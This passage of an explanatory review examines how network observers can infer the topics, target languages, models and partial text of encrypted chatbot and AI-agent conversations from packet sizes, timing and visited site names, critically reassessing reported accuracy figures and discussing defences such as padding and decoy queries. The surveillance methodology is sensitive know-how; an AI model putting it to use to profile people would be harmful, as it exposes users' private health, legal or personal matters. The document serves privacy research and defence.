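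Zhang and colleagues first studied translation, where the number of tokens depends on the target language. Models split text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary built mostly from widely used languages. A sentence in a language with little training data breaks into more pieces, and in models designed mainly for English it may need up to 13 times as many tokens as the English version. The researchers tested three translation models and up to 13 target languages. They used network response times and the lengths of the encrypted messages to identify the target language with an average precision of 76 to 83 percent. Their observer could combine as many as 50 translations by the same user. They point out that the language someone translates into can be a clue to nationality or ethnicity.

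The second case was classification, where a model sorts a text into categories and explains its choice. In sentiment analysis, for example, the model classifies a review as positive or negative. The explanations tend to be longer for some categories than for others, so an observer can use the response time to guess the category. Zhang and colleagues inferred the category 74.7 percent of the time from the response times of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own servers.

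An observer can learn much less from the length of a general chatbot's answers. A long answer may be about a diagnosis, a holiday or a legal contract, and the observer doesn't know which task the user has set. The finding matters more for specialised services, where there are few possible answers and one of them may be sensitive.

### One question among thousands

In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or tested whether detectors could tell conversations about one chosen topic from conversations about anything else, a task closer to surveillance.

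The researchers tested whether a detector could recognise questions about the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question, such as "Is it illegal to engage in money laundering?" and "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added extra spaces so that no two messages were identical, which made it less likely that a service would reuse cached work. They left 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data to test the detector on new wordings.

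McDonald and Bar Or did this with 28 models, counting a model twice if two companies hosted it. They measured success by AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), a score from 0 to 1 much like the average precision used for Tor traffic. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 0.98, but their table shows 12 above 0.98 and 17 above 0.97, so the text seems to contain a mistake. The lowest score was 0.71, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

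Packet sizes carried most of the information. For Mistral Large, a detector using only sizes scored 1.00, while the best one using only timing scored 0.64. For Google's Gemini models, however, timing did slightly better than size. Google's servers batched roughly 18 to 56 tokens per message, and the Gemini models scored between 0.82 and 0.84. Batching can't fully explain low scores, because Amazon's Nova Pro scored only 0.78 even though it sent about one token at a time, by McDonald and Bar Or's estimate.

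Scores also depended on which company hosted the model. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.98 on OpenAI's servers and 0.90 on Microsoft's. Each score therefore applies to a particular service at a particular time, and knowing which model a chatbot uses isn't enough to tell how much it leaks.

These scores also depend on the mix of conversations in the test, nearly half of which seem to have been about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also calculated each detector's precision at their assumed ratio of 10,000 to 1. The table gives their results for eight of the 28.

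| Model and host | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo, Alibaba | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 0.93 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 0.91 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
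| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 0.84 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 0.71 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, the detector caught 20 percent of the money-laundering conversations with 100 percent precision, and for eight of those it caught half with the same precision. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that an observer could pick out such conversations with almost no false alarms.

### What "100 percent precision" means

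The drop from 100 percent to 10.5 percent in the table occurs because the test was too small for the ratio. A reported precision of 100 percent means the detector raised no false alarms in the test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many off-topic conversations the test included, which McDonald and Bar Or don't report.

Their results fit a test with about 2,343 off-topic questions, which is a fifth of the 11,716. This is an inference from the printed figures. With one false alarm among 2,343, a detector with 50 percent recall would have a precision of

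0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) = 10.5 percent

and this is the value printed for four of the models. Three false alarms would give 3.8 percent and four would give 2.8 percent, and both of these values appear in the table as well. The AUPRC scores offer a separate check. A detector that has learned nothing scores about the same as the share of on-topic conversations in the test. Twenty held-out versions sent 100 times each make 2,000 on-topic conversations, and 2,000 out of 4,343 is 46 percent. The worst detector in the study scored 0.46.

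If the inference is right, a single conversation accounts for the difference between 100 percent and 10.5 percent. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers, three false alarms caused the drop from 100 to 1.5 percent.

A clean test, as noted earlier, still leaves room for a false-alarm rate above zero. The highest such rate f, at 95 percent confidence, solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

for a test with n off-topic conversations. With n = 2,343, the true rate could be as high as about 0.13 percent.

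In a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, a detector with 20 percent recall would catch 20 of the 100. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,343 off-topic conversations, it would also flag about 430 people who asked about something else, and under 5 percent of its flags would be correct. If it flagged no off-topic conversations in the test, it could raise anywhere from none to about 1,280 false alarms in the million. The share of correct flags could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 100 percent, and the test can't narrow that range.

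McDonald and Bar Or repeated each test five times with different random splits, so the detectors may have been tested on more than 2,343 different questions. But even a detector that made no mistakes on all 11,716 off-topic questions could produce about 256 false alarms in the million conversations, for the same 20 correct flags. To show that at least half of the flags would be right, the test would need about 150,000 off-topic conversations and no errors. McDonald and Bar Or also reported the best-performing detector for each model, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

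The body of the paper warns that these figures are extrapolated from a small test to an extreme ratio, and it advises reading them conservatively. The abstract gives the 100 percent figure without this warning.

The detectors may still be very good. For eight models, they caught half of the on-topic conversations without a false alarm, which is not luck, and the true error rate may be far below the upper limit. How often a flag is right also depends on how common the topic is. If one conversation in 100 were on the watched topic, about 83 percent of the conversations flagged by a detector with 20 percent recall and a false alarm rate of one in 2,343 would be on that topic. At the upper limit of the error rate, the figure would be 61 percent. No single question is that common across a whole population, but one might be among a few people whom an observer already suspects.

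### Would a real observer do better?

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an observer could achieve. A determined observer could collect more training data, follow longer conversations, watch the same person repeatedly and build better detectors.

McDonald and Bar Or tested the effect of more training data using 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, with about nine off-topic conversations for each on-topic one. The AUPRC of all three kinds of detector rose as the training data grew. A collection that size could also have given a tighter estimate of the false-alarm rate, but they report only the AUPRC. They also checked temperature, since more random answers might be harder to recognise. The detector did slightly worse at high temperatures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wei and colleagues saw a much larger effect, perhaps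 because picking out one of 50 medical questions depends more on the exact wording of the answer. McDonald and Bar Or ran their main tests at a temperature of 1.0, the most random setting they tried, so unusually repetitive answers did not inflate their scores.

They did not test longer conversations. In Carlini and Nasr's experiment, each further exchange made it easier to tell medicine from programming, but it is unknown whether the same holds for telling one topic from everything else. Long conversations also tend to change topic, and a detector trained on single answers might work poorly on them.

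They also did not test repeated observation of one person, which is probably their best argument. Suppose a detector has 20 percent recall and wrongly flags one in 2,343 conversations about other topics, and its errors are independent. Someone who asks about the watched topic ten times would get two flags on average, while someone who has a thousand conversations about other topics would have about a one in three chance of getting any. Counting flags per person would then work much better than judging single conversations.

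Errors may not be independent, however. An accountant who often asks about fraud might set off the detector repeatedly, like the nurse who looks up drug doses. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because McDonald and Bar Or drew their 11,716 Quora questions from all over the site and did not add deliberately similar ones.

They also concede that varied real traffic and network noise could make detectors perform worse. Their results are therefore a lower bound only in some respects, because the detectors could certainly improve, but the test conditions were in several ways easier than those on a real network.

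### Six kinds of request

The newest recordings come from the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues. They ran ten models on their own hardware and sent each model 60 questions, 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. The models had from about 3 billion to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with commercial chatbots.

The paper's abstract and introduction give an accuracy of 76.7 percent for recognising the category, but that figure does not appear in the results. The results table lists 67.4 percent for answers alone and 51.7 percent for questions alone (both rounded above), and 65.1 percent for the whole exchange. The 76.7 percent may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment. The 67.4 percent figure is more reliable because the paper explains how the researchers obtained it.

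Results varied between models, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and some categories were much easier to recognise than others. The program caught 80 percent of the requests for summaries and 53 percent of the requests for code. It also caught 71 percent of the adversarial requests, but about a third of the exchanges it put in that category belonged to other categories. Detecting adversarial requests may interest an employer or a state that wants to know who is testing a chatbot's limits. Each category had only ten questions, so a few unusual ones could shift any of these figures.

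The categories describe tasks, so a question about abortion law and a question about tax rules could both count as technical explanation. The benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence of whether an observer can recognise sensitive topics.

Recognising the model was easier. With five candidate models the program was right 98.5 percent of the time, and with twenty it was still right 92.2 percent of the time. It could even distinguish two models that share the same base, one of which had received further training in scientific reasoning. Rewriting the questions reduced its accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75 and 89 percent. (The researchers also tested teams of AI agents, whose traffic differs from a chat.)

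For someone who wants to keep a topic private, an observer's ability to recognise the model matters mainly as a first step towards recognising the topic. Topic detectors depend on the service, so an observer who can identify the service from its traffic knows which detector to use, even if the site's name is hidden.

### From the laboratory to today's chatbots

Whisper Leak remains the most direct test of whether an observer could find a sensitive topic among other conversations, but it covers only one topic. Most of the 100 versions ask, in slightly different words, whether money laundering is illegal, and a chatbot will answer most of them in much the same way. Recognising this answer is easier than recognising "political dissent" or "mental health", which would include thousands of different questions and answers. McDonald and Bar Or say that they haven't explored a broader set of related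 questions. They suggest that doing so might improve their detectors, but a broader topic could just as easily cause more false alarms.

A language model wrote the on-topic questions, and people wrote the off-topic ones. Real users add personal details, make mistakes, paste in documents and ask follow-up questions, so someone worried about a relative's arrest is unlikely to send one tidy sentence about the law. These differences could matter a lot, since Wei and colleagues' program lost more than half of its accuracy when only the wording of the questions changed.

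All 28 models in Whisper Leak answered through developer interfaces, which let other companies' software send questions to a model and receive the answers. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps may batch their tokens differently, and their traffic includes more than the answer. McDonald and Bar Or also recorded the traffic on cloud computers, whose connections are steadier than that of a phone on a train. Carlini and Nasr's result of 79 to 82 percent on the ChatGPT website shows that a consumer service can leak, but their test covered only two subjects and dates from 2024. *NetEcho* (2025) examined a broad set of AI applications and found that they were set up in many different ways but all still exposed a good deal of information. A result from a developer interface may therefore be too high or too low for the app that uses the same model.

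McDonald and Bar Or tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 2 and other models of that generation, most of which AI providers have since replaced. They made all their recordings before several companies introduced countermeasures in response to their warning. Carlini and Nasr found in 2024 that newer and larger models leaked more through timing, probably because companies put more effort into speeding them up, so newer services are not necessarily safer.

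No published study appears to test topic recognition on a commercial model released in 2026. The newest experiment, by Pouryousef and colleagues, used small open models and broad categories. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), a paper about finding unauthorised AI tools on company computers, cites the older topic experiments and explains why traffic analysis would be a laborious way for a company to find such tools. The company would need a point on the network where it could record the traffic and a separately trained model for each AI provider. It would still get only a probable answer and wouldn't learn which user or program was responsible. An internet provider already has the recording point and knows which household the traffic belongs to, but it would still have to train and retrain a detector for every service it wanted to watch.

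## Experiments on recovering the words of a conversation

Two studies, *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) and *NetEcho* (October 2025), have tried to recover the text of a conversation rather than just its subject. A September 2026 review of the field by Pouryousef and colleagues describes no other studies of this kind, and their own benchmark covers only models and categories.

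### What a series of lengths reveals

When a server sends each token separately, the list of token lengths rules out nearly every text that could be written, because a word of the wrong length cannot stand in a given place. It still leaves a great many. If N(ℓ) is the number of words of length ℓ that could grammatically fill a gap, the number of ways to fill n gaps is

N(ℓ₁) × N(ℓ₂) × … × N(ℓₙ)

Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says a woman has two things, named by a four-letter noun and then a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes about 796,000 possible sentences. Adding another five-letter noun would bring the total to about 720 million.

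Most of these sentences are absurd, and a language model can estimate which ones are likely. The surrounding text helps too, since a sentence that follows one about itch cream is probably also about itch cream. But the most likely text can still be wrong. Suppose an answer ends with "the result means it is cancer". If each word is a single token, "the result means it is benign" produces the same list of lengths, because "benign" also has six letters. Both sentences fit a conversation about test results, so context doesn't help choose between them.

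Batching tokens increases the number of texts that match the observed lengths, because two tokens totaling ten characters could be four and six, five and five, or three and seven.

### Guessing ChatGPT's answers

Weiss and colleagues used UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million conversations generated with an OpenAI model. They took the first answer from each of the 570,000 conversations that consisted of general questions. These answers averaged between 12 and 13 sentences. The researchers trained a language model to turn lists of token lengths back into text and tested it on 10,000 answers they had set aside.

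They also checked which services revealed token lengths in early 2024. ChatGPT, OpenAI's developer interface, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude all did, as did writing and office tools from Notion, ClickUp, Writesonic, TextCortex and CKSource. Perplexity, CopyAI and Quora's Poe may have too. The researchers did not mark Google's Bard or GitHub's Copilot as exposed.

The study became known for two figures in its March 2024 preprint, where Weiss and colleagues reported inferring the topic of 55 percent of answers and accurately reconstructing 29 percent. The version published that August gives 53 and 27 percent, and describes removing test questions that closely resembled training ones. According to the results in both versions, the figures apply only to the first sentence of each answer, although the abstracts present them as shares of the assistant's answers. The table gives the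 published results.

| Part of the answer | Topic inferred | Closely reconstructed | Identical, letter for letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| First two sentences | 45% | 20% | 7% |
| First five sentences | 39% | 14% | 3% |
| Whole answer | 38% | 9% | 1% |

"Topic inferred" and "closely reconstructed" both refer to a similarity score. A separate language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If a is the embedding of the original and b that of the guess, then

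similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Weiss and colleagues counted the topic as inferred when the score was above 0.5 and the sentence as closely reconstructed when it was above 0.9.

The preprint described the 0.5 threshold as subjective. For the published version, the researchers tested it by showing 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people, and most participants thought that pairs scoring above about 0.5 gave away the topic or content. The wording of the survey made it easy to say yes. The researchers described the second sentence as what an attacker sees, asked whether the topic was revealed "in any way", and equated this with a breach of privacy.

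Some guesses near the threshold are quite far from the original. One guess said that certain foods can help with weight loss and inflammation, when the original said that they can help with mental focus and productivity. It scored 0.53 and counted as a success. Another guess scored 0.66 for saying that alcohol can harm sleep, when the original said that it can harm the liver.

### Why the opening was easiest

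ChatGPT tended to begin its answers with a few standard phrases. For example, it would introduce a recipe as simple and classic, and it would respond to a request for an opinion by explaining that an AI language model has no personal beliefs. A model trained on thousands of such answers learns these phrases and can often identify the right one from the list of token lengths alone.

First sentences also tend to repeat the question. In one test, the program exactly recovered an opening sentence about the most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults, which would show a reader what the user had asked. Refusals may also reveal the subject, because a chatbot that declines to help usually says what it won't help with. Later sentences contain more information and fewer set phrases, so they are harder to guess.

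The set phrases probably also inflate the scores, since a guess gets credit for matching words that reveal nothing about the user. In one sentence that scored 0.80, the program got "I don't have personal experience in" right but then guessed "preparing for a career change" instead of "qualifying for a career option."

The success rate depended heavily on having examples of the chatbot's own writing. When Weiss and colleagues trained the program on ordinary web text instead, it inferred the topic of only 5 percent of first sentences. The researchers also had a model write questions on topics missing from the UltraChat sample, and the success rate on the answers fell from 53 to 28 percent. The program still sometimes succeeded on topics absent from its training data, and it perfectly recovered a sentence about the effect of Greece's economic crisis on small businesses in Athens.

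On recorded network traffic, the program inferred the topic of 18 to 53 percent of first sentences. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs. For Microsoft's Copilot, it was 30 to 41 percent, even though the program was trained only on OpenAI's answers.

Cloudflare, one of the companies the researchers warned, tried the method and described the results in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. Its engineers reproduced the supplied examples, but accuracy "varied immensely" with other answers and other models. Cloudflare also points out that an observer cannot check a guess against the real text. This is a serious limitation because, of ten first sentences guessed at the published rates, two or three would be close to the original, about five would miss even the topic, and all ten would read like normal English. The program's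 confidence gives the observer some indication of which guesses are good. In the NetEcho experiments, confidence was noticeably lower when the system had started from the wrong subject. Neither study measured how often an observer who kept only the most confident guesses would be right.

### How companies responded

Weiss and colleagues began warning companies on 1 February 2024. They report that the companies acknowledged and fixed the problem within a month, except for Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. Cloudflare started padding each message with random filler of varying length, both for models it runs and for traffic it passes on from other AI providers.

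The leak is therefore smaller at several companies than when Weiss and colleagues measured it. By October 2025, the NetEcho researchers considered the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps protected, because the apps combined batching with padding, and did not attack them. It is less clear how well developer interfaces are protected. *NetEcho* names only Cloudflare as padding that kind of traffic. However, OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for one of its software libraries, describes random characters that OpenAI adds to streamed messages by default and that developers can turn off. The page is undated, so it's unclear whether OpenAI already did this when the NetEcho researchers recorded their traffic.

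### Recovering both sides of a conversation

*NetEcho* aimed to recover both the user's question and the answer from services with some protection. As part of a wider survey of seven kinds of deployment, the researchers tested six setups: DeepSeek's chatbot and developer interface, GPT-4o's developer interface, a chatbot built on GPT, and two services they ran on their own hardware.

The researchers used two sets of questions, each covering ten subjects. The medical questions, drawn from a database of synthetic patients, listed a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a given list fitted best. The legal questions asked the model to sort clauses by type, using real contracts filed with the US financial regulator. The researchers first put thousands of these questions to each service and recorded the answers and the traffic. For a new conversation, their system found recorded examples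 with similar traffic, and language models wrote a question and an answer that fitted both the examples and the observed lengths.

According to the paper's summary, NetEcho recovers about 70 percent of the information in each conversation on average. This figure is an average of similarity scores, not the share of facts recovered. The researchers compared each guess with the original letter by letter, by shared words, and by the embedding score described above. The three scores averaged about 65 percent for medical answers, 80 percent for medical questions, 80 percent for legal answers and 55 percent for legal questions, which gives an overall mean of 70 percent.

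Little of the high score for medical questions comes from recovering text. The questions all followed one template, so they were already similar. The recorded examples that the system looked up had an embedding similarity of 0.94 to the true question before the system wrote anything, and after three rounds of improvement the score was between 0.94 and 0.96. The system had used the traffic to choose those examples, so the score does reflect a leak, but the traffic mostly revealed the kind of question. *NetEcho* does not report how a randomly chosen medical question would have scored, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.94 came from the traffic and how much from the template.

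Legal questions are a better test because each one contained a different clause. On these, the looked-up examples scored 0.47 and the final guesses scored between 0.54 and 0.58. The traffic clearly helped, but the guesses were still far from the originals. The answers were easier to recover than the questions. For DeepSeek's chatbot, which had no added protection, the recovered legal answers scored about 0.9 or higher against the originals on all three measures. For GPT-4o's developer interface, the embedding score for legal answers was 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 for the looked-up examples.

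### What "at least 50 percent similar" means

NetEcho uses the threshold from Weiss and colleagues, which counts a conversation as recovered if the guess is at least 50 percent similar to the original. By this standard, it recovered 95 percent of conversations on average, and all of them in some tests. In the medical set, however, the examples the system looked up were already more than 50 percent similar to the originals on average, on all three measures, before it wrote a question of its own.

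The threshold is a long way from reading a message. Consider two invented sentences:

- You can safely take this medicine while you are pregnant.
- You cannot safely take this medicine while you are pregnant.

They share nearly all their words and have the same subject, so their embeddings would probably be very similar, although a patient who relied on the wrong one could come to harm. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that similarity scores mainly reflect topic and largely ignore negation, so "the horse is white" and "the horse is not white" are rated as similar. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, identical except for two added words, scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. That paper used a different embedding model from Weiss and colleagues, but it describes the weakness as well known.

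An observer who recovered the wrong sentence about the medicine would still learn that the conversation concerned medicine in pregnancy. If the user was hiding a pregnancy, that is the damaging disclosure, and the mistake about the medicine's safety hardly matters. A similarity score above 0.5 is reasonable evidence that the topic has leaked, but much weaker evidence that the observer has learned what the doctor advised, what the user decided or whom they mentioned. These details are hard to recover because, as *NetEcho* notes, several different conversations can produce identical traffic.

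### What the observer has to know

Both studies give the observer considerable advantages. The observer in *NetEcho* knows which application and model the target is using, can use the same application, and can send it questions like the target's. The paper's example is a curious colleague who uses the same work tool. These assumptions are realistic for a symptom checker or a contract tool that anyone in the company can open, but much less so for a tool with private instructions or a restricted set of users.

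The observer also needs to know roughly what people ask about. NetEcho tested this by expanding the legal set to 100 types of clause, some over a hundred times as common as others, and spending about $1,000 on questions. It still counted 88 percent of conversations as recovered in one GPT-based setup and 98 percent in another. Even the clauses least like the recorded examples scored close to 50 percent. This is good evidence that the method can handle a larger and more uneven range of subjects, but every clause came from the same collection of contracts. Someone using a general chatbot may ask about unrelated subjects, such as a rash, a landlord and a quarrel with a sister.

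Recovery also takes computing time. *NetEcho* needed about 150 hours on graphics processors for 1,200 conversations, or seven and a half minutes each. That is practical for a list of suspects, but at that rate a million conversations would take about 125,000 hours, so an observer watching a whole population would have to choose whose conversations to process.

### The user's words and personal talk

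In both studies, the chatbot's answer was the main clue to the user's question. Weiss and colleagues did not reconstruct questions, but they note that an observer can infer a question from the context or when the chatbot repeats it. *NetEcho* did reconstruct questions, but had to rely on the guessed answer and on similar questions it had recorded. A detail that the user typed but the chatbot never mentioned, such as the name of a clinic, therefore has little effect on the traffic the system analyzes. The low scores for legal questions fit this explanation.

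Neither study used conversations between real people and a chatbot. The first took its answers from one collection of generated English dialogues and considered only the opening exchange of each. The second used templates. Neither therefore tested a long, rambling conversation in which someone describes a marriage or plans a demonstration, makes corrections and returns to it the next day.

Weiss and colleagues' program often recovered "Yellowstone National Park" exactly, because the phrase is common and its words have an unusual pattern of lengths. The name of a user's friend would lack these advantages, and the program would most likely replace it with a more common word of the same length.

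It is hard to predict whether longer conversations would be easier or harder to recover. Weiss and colleagues found that a good guess at the first sentence usually led to good guesses at the rest, and suggested that earlier messages could supply useful context. But *NetEcho* did worse on longer answers because its mistakes accumulated.

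## Experiments on AI agents that browse and act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and uses tools such as a search engine, a browser or a code runner until it has a result. A chatbot that answers without tools exchanges data only with its AI provider, but an agent may open dozens of websites to answer one question. What a network observer sees depends largely on whose computer opens those websites.

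### Local and remote agents

When an agent runs on the user's machine, that machine looks up and contacts every site, so the internet provider can usually read the sites' names. When the AI provider runs the agent, as OpenAI does with Operator, the AI provider's servers contact the sites, and the user's internet provider sees only the connection to the AI provider. Someone recording traffic near those servers might still see the site names, but mixed with the names of sites visited for many other users. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, monitoring software on an employee's computer also cannot observe an agent that runs entirely in the cloud.

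Some products combine the two arrangements. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working with a DeepSeek model. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic went to the company hosting the model, which ran the search. When it opened a particular page, the user's machine looked up the site and downloaded the page directly. An internet provider would therefore not see the search, but would see the names of the sites the agent opened.

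### Guessing the question from the sites

Jeong and colleagues studied local research agents, which read many web pages and write a report. They took 163 questions on subjects such as travel, health and education from three public collections for testing search engines. An open-source agent called GPT Researcher visited an average of 65 to 78 sites per question. Another agent averaged 144 in a separate experiment on personal traits, which is why the paper gives a range of 70 to 140. A language model then tried to work out each question from the list of site names.

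The paper reports recovering over 73 percent of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' questions. That figure is a similarity score, not the share of questions recovered. A second language model compared each guess with the original question and scored several kinds of match from 0 to 1. In the main test, the guesses scored 0.77 for having the same purpose and 0.74 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for being about the same thing. The scale is deliberately generous. The researchers would count a question about work visas in southern Europe as a good match for one comparing Italian and Spanish visas for remote workers, because an agent would visit similar sites for both.

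The table gives the scores for the same 20 test questions when the observer saw fewer of the sites, or when the agent also researched decoy questions.

| What the observer saw | Same purpose | Same kind of source | Same subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All site names | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 40% of site names | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 10% of site names | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 2% of site names | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
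| All site names, plus those from five decoy questions | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Hiding more than half of the names made almost no difference, probably because the sites an agent visits for one question mostly point to the same subject. If only some of those sites adopted Encrypted Client Hello, the user would therefore gain little protection. Even a guess based on 2% of the names, which is one or two sites, scored 0.28 to 0.41.

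The headline result came from site names alone, and adding the times of the visits brought no consistent improvement.

The researchers assumed that the observer records the whole session and that the user has no VPN, Tor, encrypted DNS or Encrypted Client Hello. GPT Researcher's site lists came from the agent's own logs, not from captured traffic, so they left out advertisements, trackers and the household's other online activity. AutoGen, an agent whose recordings did include advertisements and trackers, scored 0.57 for purpose and 0.63 for kind of source, though it also browsed less thoroughly. On one of the other question collections, GPT Researcher's scores fell to 0.59 and 0.62. The 73 percent is therefore near the top of the range.

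### Why a model at home is not enough

People may run a model on their own computer so that no company sees their questions. Jeong and colleagues give the example of someone using a local agent to research reproductive health. The agent visits clinic websites, support forums and medical sites, whose names alone can reveal why the person is asking. The researchers did not test such questions separately.

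Replacing OpenAI's models in GPT Researcher with openly available ones hardly changed the scores for the main set of questions (0.74 for purpose and 0.75 for kind of source). Running the model at home keeps the question away from the AI provider, but the agent's web visits still pass through the internet provider.

In this one respect, the user may be worse off than with an ordinary chatbot, whose name reveals nothing about the subject. The leak comes from the browsing, so a local model that answers from memory sends nothing for an observer to record. The researchers left out some larger open models partly because those models often answered from memory instead of searching the web.

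### A week of questions

To see how much an observer could learn by watching the same person over time, the researchers used synthetic profiles, each with 32 traits such as age, religion, income and political views. For each profile, a language model wrote 21 to 35 questions that included five of the traits, openly or indirectly. The questions were spread over seven sessions to imitate a week. A second model then guessed all 32 traits from the sites the agent visited.

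For the most exposed of the 35 test profiles, 19 of the 32 guesses scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. Most profiles had 12 to 14 such guesses after seven sessions, compared with 6 to 10 after three. The guesses were most accurate for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88).

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because most Americans have health insurance and few are veterans, so guessing the most common answer for everyone would score well without seeing any traffic. The average across demographic traits was only 0.45 after seven sessions. The questions were also written to contain some of the traits, and real people may go a week without asking anything that bears on their religion or income. The comparison between three and seven sessions is more convincing because it shows that longer observation helped with the same synthetic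 people.

### Decoys and fewer visits

Jeong and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, the agent researches decoy questions alongside the real one and discards the decoy results. For instance, while researching how to get help for a friend's depression, it might also research whether yoga or meditation is better for sleep.

The paper reports that its defences reduce the attack's effectiveness by 29 percent on average, which matches the average drop across six measures when the agent ran five decoys. One measure, a language model's overall rating of similarity, fell by 58 percent, and the other five fell by about 23 percent on average. This protection requires the agent to research six questions instead of one, and the researchers only partly measured the extra cost and delay. Mixing the real and decoy visits more thoroughly didn't help, and in most cases the observer did slightly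 better.

Decoys hid some personal traits better than others. With decoy questions written for a made-up person unlike the user, the median score fell from 0.90 to 0.68 for occupational traits and from 0.44 to 0.41 for demographic traits, but did not change for behavioural traits.

The other defence is to visit fewer sites, or to use large general ones such as Wikipedia. Agents could apparently skip most of their visits with little loss of quality. A language model rated reports based on a tenth of the sites almost as highly as reports based on all of them (8.54 against 8.55), and the rating fell clearly only at 2 percent of the sites. But the table above shows that even then an observer would get a fair idea of the question. The researchers conclude that only network-level protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity network, is robust, though a VPN operator would still see the sites.

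### Recognising an agent that runs elsewhere

When an agent runs on the AI provider's servers, the user's internet provider can't see a list of the sites it visits, but the agent's work still affects the traffic on the user's connection. For example, an image generator may send a short description, pause, and then send a large file, while a plain text answer arrives much more evenly.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system built to recognise such patterns. The researchers studied GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users create for tasks such as writing emails or finding research papers. OpenAI runs all the tools these GPTs use, and encryption hides which GPT a person has opened. The researchers recorded their own conversations with 50 GPTs and trained a program to tell the GPTs apart.

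They report the F1-score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1-score across the 50 GPTs was 0.866 when the observer could also see other traffic the page caused, such as files from outside companies. In tests that added GPTs the program had not seen before, the median score stayed above 0.80. In 94 percent of cases, the program also recognised which of five kinds of activity was under way.

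The researchers wrote their questions to make each GPT use its special functions, because a GPT built to write emails may answer a casual health question in text like any other chatbot. Real users ask such questions too, and their conversations would be harder to recognise. The tests also assumed that a person uses one GPT at a time, with no interference from other online activity. OpenAI's catalogue held 755,297 GPTs in October 2024, so a real observer would encounter far more unfamiliar ones than any test could include.

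An observer who recognises a specialised agent may learn the subject of the conversation from that alone. If the observer concludes that someone is using a GPT for diagnosing illnesses, for example, the conversation is probably about an illness. This is more like seeing someone visit a clinic's website than seeing them use an ordinary chat.

The researchers also used AgentPrint to guess users' occupations from the GPTs they used. They simulated 3,306 users from 551 occupations in which language models are especially useful, and sorted the occupations into 12 broad categories. AgentPrint's top three guesses included the right category 73.9 percent of the time. Three random guesses would include it 25 percent of the time if the categories were equally common. Across all 923 occupations in the database, AgentPrint's rate fell to 58.9 percent.

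With 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 percent. This test used the participants' preferences among agents, not recordings of their daily traffic, and with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 80 percent. Using any one agent is also uncertain evidence of a person's occupation. The researchers suggest that use of a diagnosis agent could identify someone as a doctor, but a worried patient might use the same agent.

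They suggest adding dummy packets, batching or reshaping the traffic as defences, but say that a full evaluation remains to be done.

### Simulated browsing styles

*PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026) tested whether traffic reveals what kind of person is browsing, even when many people use the same site. Instead of human participants, the study used a language model that played 15 characters, including a price-sensitive shopper, a sceptical fact-checker and an impatient skimmer. The model directed a browser on ten sites, among them Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn.

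With traffic from all ten sites mixed together, a program given a stretch of 1,000 packets picked the right character about 84 percent of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives about 80 percent for what seems to be the same test. On single sites, the figure ranged from 75 percent for CNN to 92 percent for Amazon. These tests also included characters from outside the list of 15, which the program was supposed to label "other", but it assigned 34 percent of their samples to a character on the list.

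The researchers argue that even a wrong match could be useful for profiling, since an unfamiliar browsing style may resemble a known one, but it could equally mislabel someone. More importantly, the result may not apply to people. The program learned to tell which of 15 sets of instructions a single language model was following, and each set was written to be distinctive. A real person may be impatient on a news site and careful when buying a washing machine. The study is better evidence that an agent's instructions can be inferred from its traffic than that an internet provider could sort its customers by personality.

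### Recognising the task

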